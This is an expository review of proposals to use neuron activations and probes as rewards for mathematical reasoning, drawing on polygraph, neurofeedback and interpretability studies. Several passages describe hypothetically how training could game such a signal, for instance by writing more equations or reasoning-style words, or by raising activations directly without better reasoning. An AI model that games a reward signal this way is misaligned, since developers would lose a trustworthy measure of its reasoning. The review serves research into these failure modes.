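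Researchers who study language models can take this reply much further, because they can record every neuron on millions of texts and measure how selective each one is. However, a bigger database won't help if its labels describe the wrong thing. Poldrack noted that BrainMap sorts experiments into coarse categories such as language, memory and reasoning, while reverse inference is meant to identify specific processes. A database of texts has the same weakness. Researchers can easily label a text as mathematical, and can often label its answer as right or wrong, but neither label shows whether the model used its mathematical machinery to process the text. A neuron could therefore be extremely selective for mathematical text, and a good detector of the topic, while its activity showed little about whether the model engaged that machinery.

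### The polygraph and rare events

A signal can be much more informative than activity in Broca's area and still lead to mostly wrong answers. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the charts to judge whether the person is lying. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence on polygraphs for the government, which was using them to screen employees at its nuclear laboratories.

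The National Research Council examined 52 sets of laboratory data and found that polygraph results were associated with deception in a variety of controlled situations. It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance, though well below perfection. But the bodily reactions a polygraph measures have other causes. One is the fear of being judged a liar, which honest people can feel too, especially if they know that others believe them guilty.

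The Council worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which is higher than it expected polygraphs to achieve in practice. An index of 0.90 means that a randomly chosen spy would produce a more suspicious chart than a randomly chosen loyal employee nine times out of ten. The results depend on how suspicious a chart must be for the employee to fail.

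| Threshold for failing | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, spies are five times as likely to fail as loyal employees, so the Bayes factor is 5, about twice the one for Broca's area. Yet 99.5% of the people who fail are innocent, because there are so few spies. At the strict threshold, the Bayes factor is about 51, which counts as strong evidence, but 95% of those who fail are still innocent and eight of the ten spies pass. If half of the employees were spies, 83% of those who failed at the sensitive threshold would be guilty.

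When a reward is applied to a model's own answers, a correct solution to a problem that the model almost never solves is the equivalent of a spy. An internal reward would be most valuable on such problems, since outcome rewards give the model nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand succeeds and that an activation signal is as accurate as the polygraph in the Council's example. If the developer rewards every attempt above the sensitive threshold, the rewarded attempts will be correct five times as often as the average attempt. But the developer will also reward about 200 wrong solutions for each correct one, and training will reinforce whatever features those solutions share. With mathematics neurons, the shared feature might be dense algebra, just as it might be nervousness among people wrongly flagged by a polygraph.

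YFPO avoids this problem because its data already include labels for the better solution in each pair, so the neuron margin doesn't have to detect correct solutions. The problem would arise if developers used the margin to replace the labels, which is the more ambitious use of an internal signal and would save the most money.

The Council advised using a failed polygraph test, if at all, only as a reason for further investigation. It compared this to medicine, where doctors follow up an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one. A developer could similarly use activations to choose which solutions deserve an expensive check by an expert or a stronger model. The reward would then depend on the check, so a false positive would waste some money without teaching the model anything wrong.

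All of these accuracy figures are for people who haven't learned to beat the test. Examinees can alter every response the polygraph measures, by physical or mental means, and in some laboratory studies this let liars pass. The Council considered such countermeasures a serious threat, particularly from spies with the motive and resources to practise. It also warned that, without a tested theory of what produces the responses, it is hard to apply results from one setting to another. Both warnings apply to a signal that a developer calibrates on an ordinary model and then uses as a reward, because training will reinforce whatever raises the signal.

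### Rewarding single brain cells

In *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969), Eberhard Fetz gave monkeys a food pellet when a single cell in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, fired at a high rate. The monkeys usually also heard or saw a signal that tracked the cell's firing rate. After several training sessions, they could raise the activity of a newly chosen cell by 50% to 500%.

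That leaves open what else changes when the firing rate goes up. In *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, Fetz and Finocchio (1971) recorded single motor cortex cells together with four muscles of a monkey's arm. The cell they describe in most detail fired when the monkey bent its elbow, peaking about 100 milliseconds before the biceps did. It also fired when they locked the arm in a cast and gave the monkey juice for tensing the biceps alone. When they rewarded bursts of the cell's activity, whatever the muscles did, the biceps and both wrist muscles still contracted with the bursts.

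Then they changed the rule so that the cell had to fire while all four muscles stayed quiet. After about 15 minutes and roughly 100 rewards, the monkey was making the cell fire in bursts with no measurable muscle activity. Fetz and Finocchio tried the same with five other cells. In every case, muscle activity fell by 80% to 100%, with little or no decrease in the cell's bursts.

They also tried the reverse, rewarding the monkey for contracting its biceps while the cell stayed quiet. Over 25 minutes, biceps activity rose by 300% and the cell's activity fell by only 10%. The monkey had already been working for seven hours, so fatigue or a lack of thirst may explain why the cell didn't stop firing.

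The connection between cell and muscle survived while the reward depended on the cell alone, and broke only when the monkey began to lose its juice for muscle activity. YFPO resembles the first condition, because nothing in its loss penalises good reasoning, so these results alone don't show that YFPO would separate neuron activations from reasoning. They do show how quickly a correlation can disappear once there is an advantage in separating the two, even if it held across several kinds of behaviour. In a language model, the advantage could come from another part of the training, such as a penalty on long answers that discourages careful calculation while the neuron bonus still rewards high activations.

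Fetz and Finocchio also argued that a consistent correlation in time is necessary but not sufficient for a causal relation, and that breaking the correlation doesn't disprove the relation. A cell may help to drive a muscle in normal movement even if the monkey can learn to activate the cell without the muscle. They suggested testing how stable a correlation is by rewarding the monkey for breaking it. Researchers could test a model's neurons in the same way, by rewarding high activations in the chosen set together with wrong answers and measuring how much training it takes before the two occur together. If it takes very little, the activations are a poor guide to correctness under training.

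*Functional relations between primate motor cortex cells and muscles* (Fetz and Cheney, 1987) describes a later method for separating causal connections from coincidence. The method averages a muscle's activity over the moments just after each of a cell's many firings. For some cells, the average rises briefly so soon after the firing that a nearly direct connection to the muscle is the likely explanation. These connections stayed much the same from one kind of movement to another, but the cells' overall activity was an unreliable guide to what their muscles were doing. Of 23 such cells recorded during both careful wrist movements and a strong grip, 14 had activity that did not match their muscles' activity. For example, one cell's activity dropped sharply during the grip while its muscles were working hard.

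This result matters for rewards based on neurons. Even if a researcher proves that a neuron contributes causally to correct arithmetic, a higher activation may not mean more or better arithmetic, because the model may have other ways of doing the same calculations and may use this neuron only for certain kinds of problem.

Researchers disagree about what an animal learns when it gains control of a cell. *Neural representation and modulation of volitional motivation in response to escalating efforts* holds that voluntary control of a cell has no direct relationship to the cell's normal function, so experimenters can reward any pattern they choose. Hwang, Bailey and Andersen (2013), in *Volitional Control of Neural Activity Relies on the Natural Motor Repertoire*, argue instead that animals raise a cell's activity by using the patterns they already use for natural movements. If models also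 relied on their existing patterns, that would be encouraging for YFPO, because the easiest way to activate mathematics neurons would be to do mathematics.

But an existing behaviour that raises the signal may not be the one the experimenter wants. *Volitional enhancement of firing synchrony and oscillation by neuronal operant conditioning* warns that experimenters should always check whether they have accidentally reinforced a body movement instead of the cell's activity. Similarly, a model rewarded for activations on its own answers might learn to write more equations, which would raise the score by changing the topic of the text.

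Neurofeedback applies the procedure to people, who watch or listen to a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. If they feel or perform better afterwards, the cause could be the training of that particular signal, the hours of concentration, the attention from staff or the expectation of improvement. A sham-controlled trial tests whether the training matters by giving some participants feedback that doesn't depend on the activity being trained. If both groups improve equally, learning to control the signal didn't cause the improvement. Le's experiments lack a random-neuron control, which would serve the same purpose.

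### Where the comparison with reflexes fails

Neuron activations have several of the properties that make reflexes useful. The model doesn't select them the way it selects words, so they may differ between two solutions that read equally well. They take little compute to measure, and because they are graded, a score can distinguish slight from strong activity and track it from one token to the next.

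However, people trust an involuntary signal mainly because the person giving it can't easily change it, and rewards weaken that protection even for true reflexes. Experimenters have trained monkeys to strengthen or weaken a stretch reflex in the arm over several weeks by rewarding the change. The protection is much weaker still in YFPO. A monkey has to find out by trial and error what makes a cell fire, whereas the training algorithm in YFPO uses the gradient to adjust each trainable weight in the direction that increases the neuron margin. It is therefore accurate to call the activations involuntary in a finished model, but misleading to do so during training.

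A developer can restore part of the protection by letting the model write its own solutions but reading the activations from a frozen copy. The model could then change its score only by changing what it writes, much as a person taking a polygraph test can affect the reading only through their own body. Training could no longer raise the activations directly, but it could still favour text that happens to activate the frozen copy's neurons.

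The other difference is that a reflex usually lies outside the process it reveals. For example, eye drops can widen a person's pupils without affecting their arithmetic. A neuron's activation, however, is part of the model's computation, so changing it can change what later layers compute. Rewarding it might therefore improve the model's reasoning directly, or it might disrupt a calculation that was working well.

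## What selecting neurons on mathematical text shows

As with brain regions, a neuron's activity is good evidence of a process only if the neuron is selective for that process. Every measurement of selectivity compares the neuron's activity on two sets of texts, so the choice of sets determines what the neuron appears to be selective for.

### Three ways to call a neuron mathematical

The simplest criterion is how often a neuron is active. A researcher sets a threshold, runs the model on mathematical text and on a broad sample of other text, and keeps the neurons that pass the threshold more often on the mathematical text. This finds neurons that help with calculation, but also any neuron that responds to numerals, equals signs or the word "therefore". It also treats a neuron that barely passes the threshold the same as a strongly active one.

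Comparing a neuron's average activation on two sets of texts takes into account how strongly it activates. The usual measure is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Ideally the sets would differ only in the property of interest, but such sets are hard to find. If one contains worked solutions and the other news stories, a large difference may come from the notation, the step-by-step layout or the formal tone. Computer code would be a better comparison for ruling out symbols as the cause, and essays on the history of mathematics would be better for ruling out vocabulary.

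Attribution methods, such as the AttnLRP method behind YFPO, come closer to measuring whether the model uses a neuron, because a neuron scores highly only if it contributed to the model's output. However, many of the tokens in a worked solution are ordinary words, so a neuron that helps the model write grammatical sentences will also be relevant to mathematical text. Identifying neurons specific to mathematics therefore requires comparing the relevance ranking with one from other text, or using pairs of problems that differ in a single number. Even then, a high score shows only that the neuron contributed to the output, which may have been wrong.

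### One signal, two AUCs

A neuron can detect mathematical text very well and still barely distinguish good mathematics from bad. Researchers often measure how well a value separates two groups by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the value is higher for a random item from one group than for a random item from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The accuracy index in the polygraph example is also an AUC.

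If the values in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. Suppose a signal is 2 standard deviations higher on mathematical text than on other text, but only 0.1 standard deviations higher on correct solutions than on wrong ones. The AUC for topic is Φ(1.41) = 0.92, and the AUC for correctness is Φ(0.07) = 0.53. Given 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, choosing the one with the higher signal would be right about 53 times, and tossing a coin would be right about 50 times. Yet a procedure that ranks signals by how well they separate mathematics from other text would put this one near the top.

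Averaging many neurons could help, but neurons that process the same text tend to vary together, which limits the benefit. If 1,024 neurons each had these two differences and their random variations were independent, the AUC of their average for correctness would be 0.99. With a correlation of only 0.1 between every two neurons, it would be 0.59, while the AUC for topic would be almost 1.

Selecting neurons by comparing correct solutions with wrong ones has its own confounds. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from a public collection of GRPO outputs. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts. A small subset of its 16,384 features separated the two groups, but so did a simple classifier that only counted words and phrases,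 with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts.

Much of the difference was in whether the solution was complete. The typical high-reward solution had 1,211 words and the typical low-reward one had 453. Among high-reward solutions, 99% put their final answer in a box, compared with 69% of low-reward ones. Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer alone gave an AUC of 0.70, although this varied widely between parts of the data. Nagilla and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The same confound would also affect YFPO's preference pairs if the rejected solutions tended to be shorter or unfinished.

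### Neurons selected by the words they promote

Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens*, also looked for arithmetic neurons, but did so by examining which tokens each neuron promotes. A neuron promotes a token if its value, the vector it adds to the residual stream, makes that token more likely to come next. Rai and Yao collected the most active neurons while Llama 2-7B worked on school math problems, and asked GPT-4 whether the tokens each one promoted expressed one of seven concepts, such as addition. They found 113 neurons that did, of which 65 promoted logical connectors such as "therefore" and 18 promoted words and symbols for addition.

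The logic neurons were often active at the start of a sentence, and the arithmetic neurons were active mostly at numbers and arithmetic symbols. This pattern fits neurons that help with reasoning, but it also fits neurons that simply predict the usual words and symbols.

Another experiment suggests that the text matters a great deal. Rai and Yao varied the eight worked examples in the model's prompts and counted how often the 113 neurons were among the most active in their layers while the model read the prompts.

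| Examples in the prompt | Activations counted | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,119 | 16.83% |
| Addition only | 1,350 | 13.26% |
| Without equations | 842 | 12.58% |
| Results replaced by unrelated words | 1,087 | 7.58% |

In the last version, a name like "Dawson" replaced the result of an equation such as 21 − 15 = 6. Accuracy fell by more than half, but the neurons were active almost as often as with the standard prompt, and their average activation was nearly identical (2.50 and 2.51). The examples with only addition produced the most activations but lower accuracy than the standard ones. The counts were taken while the model read the examples, so they don't show what the neurons did while it wrote its own solutions.

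The examples without equations contained no arithmetic operators, yet they activated the addition neurons 449 times, compared with 599 for the standard examples. This is evidence that these neurons respond to more than symbols. The model may have recognised that the stories called for addition. But one of the neurons promotes the word "and" as well as the plus sign, so some of the activations may have had nothing to do with arithmetic. Rai and Yao warn that prompting the model to write a string of mathematical words could "fake" the signal.

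### Features selected by reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They first compared the reasoning DeepSeek's R1 model wrote for a set of problems with the reference solutions, looking for words that were much more common in the reasoning. From these they chose ten that express doubt, reflection or exploration, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively".

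They then scored each feature of a sparse autoencoder by its activation near these words:

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\,0.7} - \frac{\mu_i(N)}{\sum_j \mu_j(N)}$$

μ_i(*R*) is the average activation of feature *i* near a reasoning word, from two tokens before it to three tokens after. μ_i(*N*) is its average activation everywhere else. Dividing each average by the total over all features gives the feature's share. *H_i* measures how evenly the feature's activation is spread over the ten reasoning words, from 0 if it is active near only one of them to 1 if it is equally active near all ten.

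Suppose a feature has 0.20% of all activation near reasoning words and 0.05% elsewhere. If it responds equally near all ten words, its score is 0.20% − 0.05% = 0.15%. If it responds near only two, *H* is 0.30 and the score falls to about 0.04%. If it responds near only one, the score is negative. The formula filters out features that respond to only one word, but a feature that responds to hesitant wording in general would score very well.

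Galichin and colleagues examined the texts that activated the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 of the features reflected uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They also argue that these features do more than detect words. A word detector should appear in any model that processes the words, so they trained autoencoders on the original Llama model as well. Only 4% of the 46 features appeared when that model processed reasoning text, compared with between 51% and 60% when the reasoning model processed the same kind of text.

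This is the paper's best evidence against a purely verbal explanation, but it doesn't rule one out. Galichin and colleagues counted a feature as present only if its direction closely matched the original, and training may have rotated some directions without changing what they represent. Learning to reason in R1's style also involves learning when to write words like "perhaps", which could require new features for wording.

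### Activating reasoning features with a few words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether wording alone can activate features like these. They studied six models, including the same reasoning model with Galichin and colleagues' own autoencoder. In each setting, they compared short passages of written reasoning with passages of general web text and selected the 100 features with the largest Cohen's *d*. They then found the tokens that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into the web text, and measured the change in activation.

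They counted an increase of at least 0.8 standard deviations as a large effect and one of at least 0.2 as at least a weak effect. The results below are for features they selected on solutions to hard mathematics problems, and the ranges cover three layers of the same model.

| Model | Features with a large effect | Features with at least a weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58–66% | 89–90% |
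| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54% | 45–79% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning Llama 8B | 46% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 56% |

Ma and colleagues report as their main result that 45% to 90% of features responded to inserted words, but most effects in the two Gemma 2 models were weak. In Gemma 3 4B, a few words without any reasoning often greatly increased a feature's activation. The researchers also rated each feature by its strongest effect among several ways of inserting words, which makes weak effects easier to find by chance.

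Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on the features that didn't respond to inserted words. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature responded to and wrote counterexamples, which included texts without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer did. Gemini classified none of the 248 features in the main experiments as a genuine reasoning feature, nor any of another 117 features from the other three models. Many responded to planning phrases such as "Let's break down".

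Searching for exceptions for up to ten rounds is a very demanding test, and no feature passed it, so it's unclear whether a genuine reasoning feature would. Ma and colleagues also accept that a feature may respond to both wording and reasoning, or that many features may represent reasoning together. They selected features by Cohen's *d*, not ReasonScore, so they didn't test Galichin and colleagues' set of 46 features. Their results still show that a large difference in a feature's activation between reasoning and ordinary text is poor evidence that the feature represents reasoning.

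The penalty in sparse autoencoders may worsen the confound between reasoning and its usual wording. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which reasoning text produces a fixed signal for a cue word and a more varied signal spread across many directions. The penalty shrinks every number by a fixed amount and turns small ones into zero. If the cue has a strength of 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.2, the remaining 0.8 contains 64% of the original energy (the square of the strength). If the varied signal has the same total energy but divides it among 100 directions, each has a typical strength of only 0.1, and about 1% of the energy remains. YFPO reads activations without this penalty, so the calculation doesn't apply to it, but the confound still does.

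In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) offer a way to tell word-driven features from those that depend on a wider context. They measure how strongly each preceding token influences a feature's activation, convert these influences into shares, and calculate the entropy of the shares in bits. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the influence and 3 if eight tokens have equal shares. Context-dependent reasoning features had higher entropy than word-driven ones in 73% to 84% of pairs (an AUC of 0.73 to 0.84). Features with higher entropy were also less likely to respond to inserted words.

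Some features depend on much more than a few nearby words. A high score rules out a simple word detector but not a feature that represents the passage's topic, because Lin and colleagues expect any feature that draws on evidence across a passage to score high.

### How far domains share neurons

If a model has a part that specializes in mathematics, different mathematical tasks should use many of the same neurons, and unrelated tasks should mostly use other neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning.

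Their comparison sets are much better suited to finding engagement. Each set pairs nearly identical problems that have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by the difference between its activations on the two problems, multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for one answer over the other. If a neuron's activation is 1.2 on one problem and 0.7 on the other, and the gradient is 0.4, its score is (1.2 − 0.7) × 0.4 = 0.2. A neuron that responds only to the plus sign has the same activation on both problems, so it scores zero.

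For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. Overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of 1,000 neurons would share about 229 neurons at the first rate and 58 at the second, while random sets would share about one. Mathematics also shared more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning, so some of the neurons that researchers find with arithmetic problems might be more accurately called "formal reasoning neurons".

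Shared vocabulary could explain some of the overlap, since physical problems all mention objects and social ones all mention people. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. Its neurons showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the three kinds of reasoning. GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways, so it isn't a perfect control, but the result is still good evidence that the overlap in the larger models depends on being able to do the tasks.

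Other methods also find separate sets, though their figures aren't directly comparable. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) examined six models whose layers use only some of their neurons for each token. When it selected the top 1% of neurons, samples from the same domain shared 51% to 68% of their selected neurons, and samples from different domains shared 8% to 13%. But sets based on two different text formats shared only 35% on average, which suggests that format considerably influences which neurons a researcher finds. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of coordinates at the down projection for mathematics, programming and general text, and the three sets had 8.5% in common.

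Low overlap can also result from the selection method. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) selected the top 2% of neurons for each of several subjects. No two sets overlapped by more than 1.7%, and most pairs had almost no overlap, whereas random sets of that size would overlap by about 1%. The method therefore probably favours neurons that distinguish one subject from the others, which almost guarantees that the sets will be separate. Despite the low overlap, the sets did not behave as separate functional units in the model.

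*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that the neurons that predict a false answer also vary from one field to another. A set validated on school mathematics might therefore be a poor predictor of errors in other fields, such as computer code.

Different selection methods agree when they use the same kind of evidence. Ma and colleagues repeated part of their study with features ranked by AUC and by how often they were active, and these rankings largely chose the same features as Cohen's *d*. This suggests that the choice of statistic matters little, but it doesn't support any particular interpretation of the features, because all three rankings compared activations on the same two sets of texts and so had the same confounds. Activation and relevance are less alike as selection criteria. In Le and Li's language experiment, switching off the English neurons chosen by relevance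 did far more damage than switching off those chosen by activation.

### From selectivity to engagement

High activation on mathematical text shows that a neuron carries information about the topic. Testing for engagement would require texts that have the topic without the engagement, or the reverse. If the neurons track engagement, their activations should be high on the baker's recipe question and low on the essay about Newton and Leibniz. They should also stay low when the model writes a list of words such as "plus", "equals" and "therefore". Running Le's 1,024 neurons on a few hundred texts of each kind would take very little computing time.

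Han and colleagues' pairs provide stronger evidence of engagement, because the neurons they identify carry information that affects the answer. But their method can miss neurons that matter. For example, a neuron that starts addition regardless of the numbers has the same activation on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so it scores zero. The method also measures each neuron only at the last token before the answer, on short problems that the model solved in both versions. YFPO, by contrast, averages activations over whole solutions, including wrong ones.

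Even if the right neurons were selected, their activations would not necessarily make a good reward. The neuron with activations of 1.2 and 0.7 may be equally involved in both problems, and the difference may reflect which numbers the model is adding. Rewarding higher activation would then favour certain numbers without making the model do more arithmetic.

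## Whether activations predict correct answers

A neuron can contribute to arithmetic even if its activation doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct. To test whether activations predict correctness, researchers compare activations from right and wrong answers, and several teams report strong results. However, many of these comparisons mix easy and hard questions, so a signal can do well just by reflecting question difficulty.

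### Counting the neurons a response uses

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, counted how many different neurons a model uses while it writes a response. They scored each neuron at each token by how strongly it promoted the token that the model wrote. The score is the neuron's gate number, after Swish, multiplied by the effect of the neuron's value on that token. The 500 highest-scoring neurons across all layers counted as activated at that token. To save computation, they considered only the top 64 in each layer. They collected the activated neurons in chunks of 32 tokens and took the union of the chunks, so the final set contains every neuron activated at least once.

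The size of a response's set of activated neurons measures how varied the neurons are, not how strongly they activate. Suppose that only two neurons counted as activated at each token. A three-token response that activates A and B, then A and B again, then A and C has a set of three neurons. One that activates A and B, then C and D, then E and F has a set of six, even though it has the same number of activated neurons at each token.

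The published formula also leaves out the up number. A neuron with a positive gate number and a negative up number suppresses the tokens that its value would otherwise promote, but the formula would count it as promoting them.

Chen and colleagues generated 64 responses to each problem in the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, using Qwen3-4B-Think, a model trained to reason at length. Correct responses activated substantially fewer distinct neurons than wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to wrong responses repeatedly changing strategy, which activates new neurons each time. The number of activated neurons also rose with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

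Longer responses have more chances to activate new neurons, so length could explain the result. However, Chen and colleagues report that correct responses had activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones after the same number of tokens. Difficulty could still explain the result, because a hard problem could cause both more changes of strategy and more mistakes.

### Choosing an answer by agreement

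The researchers also compared the neuron sets of different responses to the same problem. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which Han and colleagues used to compare tasks. Two sets of 20,000 neurons with 15,000 in common have an index of 15,000 / 25,000 = 0.6. Correct responses tended to have similar neuron sets, while wrong ones were more often outliers.

This suggests a way of choosing among 64 responses without checking any of them. One method adds up each response's similarities to its nearest neighbours and picks the response with the highest total. Another picks the response with the fewest activated neurons. The table compares these two methods with the average response and with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

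| Model and test | Average response | Majority vote | Neuron agreement | Fewest neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think, AIME | 74.6% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think, GPQA | 66.3% | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, AIME | 70.6% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 75.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, GPQA | 58.1% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME | 51.7% | 66.7% | 55.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, GPQA | 59.2% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

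Agreement between neurons did about as well as majority voting for the two reasoning models but much worse for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on AIME. It probably works much like voting, since responses that take the same approach will contain similar text and activate similar neurons. If the model's most common approach is wrong, both methods will tend to select it.

The gains over the average response can't come from differences in problem difficulty, because the methods choose between responses to the same problem. They could still come from length, but Chen and colleagues also chose after only 32 tokens, when all the responses were equally long. When they picked the response with the fewest activated neurons at that point, the three models solved 131 of 180 AIME problems between them. Random choice would solve about 118 on average, with a standard deviation of at most 6, so this is decent evidence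 that early activations carry some information about whether a particular attempt will succeed.

Unlike voting, neuron agreement can be used when responses have no short answer to compare, as in programming. Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that it consistently improves on the average response on code, but in their results table it scored below the average in four of nine combinations of model and test. Choosing the response that used the fewest neurons scored below the average in seven. In some cases, choosing the response that used the most neurons was better than choosing the one that used the fewest. Chen and colleagues suggest that programming draws on a wider range of knowledge and allows more valid solutions. A reward for using few neurons might therefore help with mathematics but hurt with code.

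### Fewer neurons or stronger activations

Chen and colleagues treat fewer activated neurons as a good sign, while YFPO rewards higher activations. The two methods can agree because they measure different quantities. Chen and colleagues count activated neurons across the whole network, and YFPO averages the activation strength of 1,024 chosen ones. For example, both methods would prefer a good solution that activates 20,000 different neurons and averages 0.50 in the chosen set over a poor one that activates 30,000 and averages 0.45.

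The two quantities can also change independently. Chen and colleagues rank the neurons at each token, so doubling every activation would not change their count but would double the score in YFPO's first version. Even if training made all of YFPO's chosen neurons active at some point in a response, they could add at most 1,024 to the count.

So the neuron counts are evidence against the general idea that more activity means better reasoning, but not against YFPO. To find out whether activity in a particular set of neurons indicates better reasoning, researchers have to test that set.

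### Predicting which models will reason well

In *Soundness-Aware Level*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used internal measurements to predict how well a model would do on mathematics after reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. They studied seven base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features and counted how often the features occurred together while the model processed mathematical text. Roughly, if features A and B occur together in 1,000 texts and C also occurs in 900 of them, the rule "A and B imply C" gets a probability of 0.90.

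DeepSeek-R1 then labelled each rule as strict, plausible or noise, based on written descriptions of its features. The Soundness-Aware Level (SAL) measures how different the probabilities are for these three groups of rules. It is zero if the three distributions are identical and log₂ 3, or about 1.58, if they don't overlap at all. Wu and colleagues fitted this curve to the models' error rates after reinforcement learning:

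$$\text{error rate} = \exp\left(-4.25 \times \mathrm{SAL}^{1.09}\right)$$

The curve predicts that a model with a SAL of 0.06 will get about 82% of problems wrong, and one with a SAL of 0.20 about 48%. It explained 98.5% of the variation among the seven models (R² = 0.985). Predicting each model from a curve fitted to the other six gave an R² of 0.87.

That relationship is strong, but it is based on only seven models, four of them from the same family. A much simpler predictor, accuracy before reinforcement learning on a set of competition problems called MATH500, did slightly better. It ranked the models in the same order as their average accuracy afterwards, while SAL swapped one neighbouring pair. Wu and colleagues point out that SAL doesn't need problems with known answers, although it does need an autoencoder for every model and another model to judge the rules. They also acknowledge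 that they did not test experimentally whether SAL causes better reasoning.

Some of the rules are less logical than their labels suggest. For example, one "strict" rule predicts that an equivalence sign and the variable *a* will occur with an algebraic equation, which reflects the conventions of mathematical writing as much as mathematics itself.

More importantly for rewards, SAL is a property of a whole model. It may help to predict which of two models will perform better, but it is the same for every response a model writes, so it can't distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. To use SAL as a reward for individual responses, researchers would need to define a version that varies between responses and show that it is higher for correct ones.

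### Correctness probes on new datasets

Probes give each response its own score, and researchers train them directly on right and wrong answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split models' long reasoning into passages at words such as "wait" and had another language model mark the intermediate answers as right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier to predict those marks from the activations at the end of each passage. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUC on AIME problems was above 0.9.

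They then tested whether a probe trained on one dataset works on another. These are the AUCs for an 8-billion-parameter model. KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

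The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but the one trained on GSM8K was only slightly better than chance on logic puzzles. Oddly, the probe trained on logic puzzles did better on AIME than on logic puzzles. Even where the probes ranked AIME answers well, their probabilities were unreliable. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.25 to 0.31, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. These gaps matter if a developer wants to reward every answer that a probe rates above a threshold such as 80%.

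*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler classifier. It subtracts the activations at the start of a model's reasoning from those at the end, and averages the differences separately for 10,000 correct and 10,000 wrong solutions. It labels a new solution correct if its difference is closer to the correct average than to the wrong one. Only 45% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 solutions were right, and the method classified 80.9% of the solutions correctly. For a 4-billion-parameter model, it classified 81.1% correctly, but calling every solution correct would have scored 79.2%.

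Liang and colleagues also used the method to choose the best of 64 solutions to each problem. For the smaller model, the chosen solutions to AIME 2024 were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for an average solution. The gains were less reliable on a new subject. When they used the averages from mathematics to choose GPQA answers, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 46.5% for the smaller model and from 54.9% to 56.6% for another, but fell from 55.2% to 52.5% for the third. The method worked better on models trained by reinforcement learning than on models trained to imitate correct solutions, possibly because imitation training had given those models little feedback about wrong answers.

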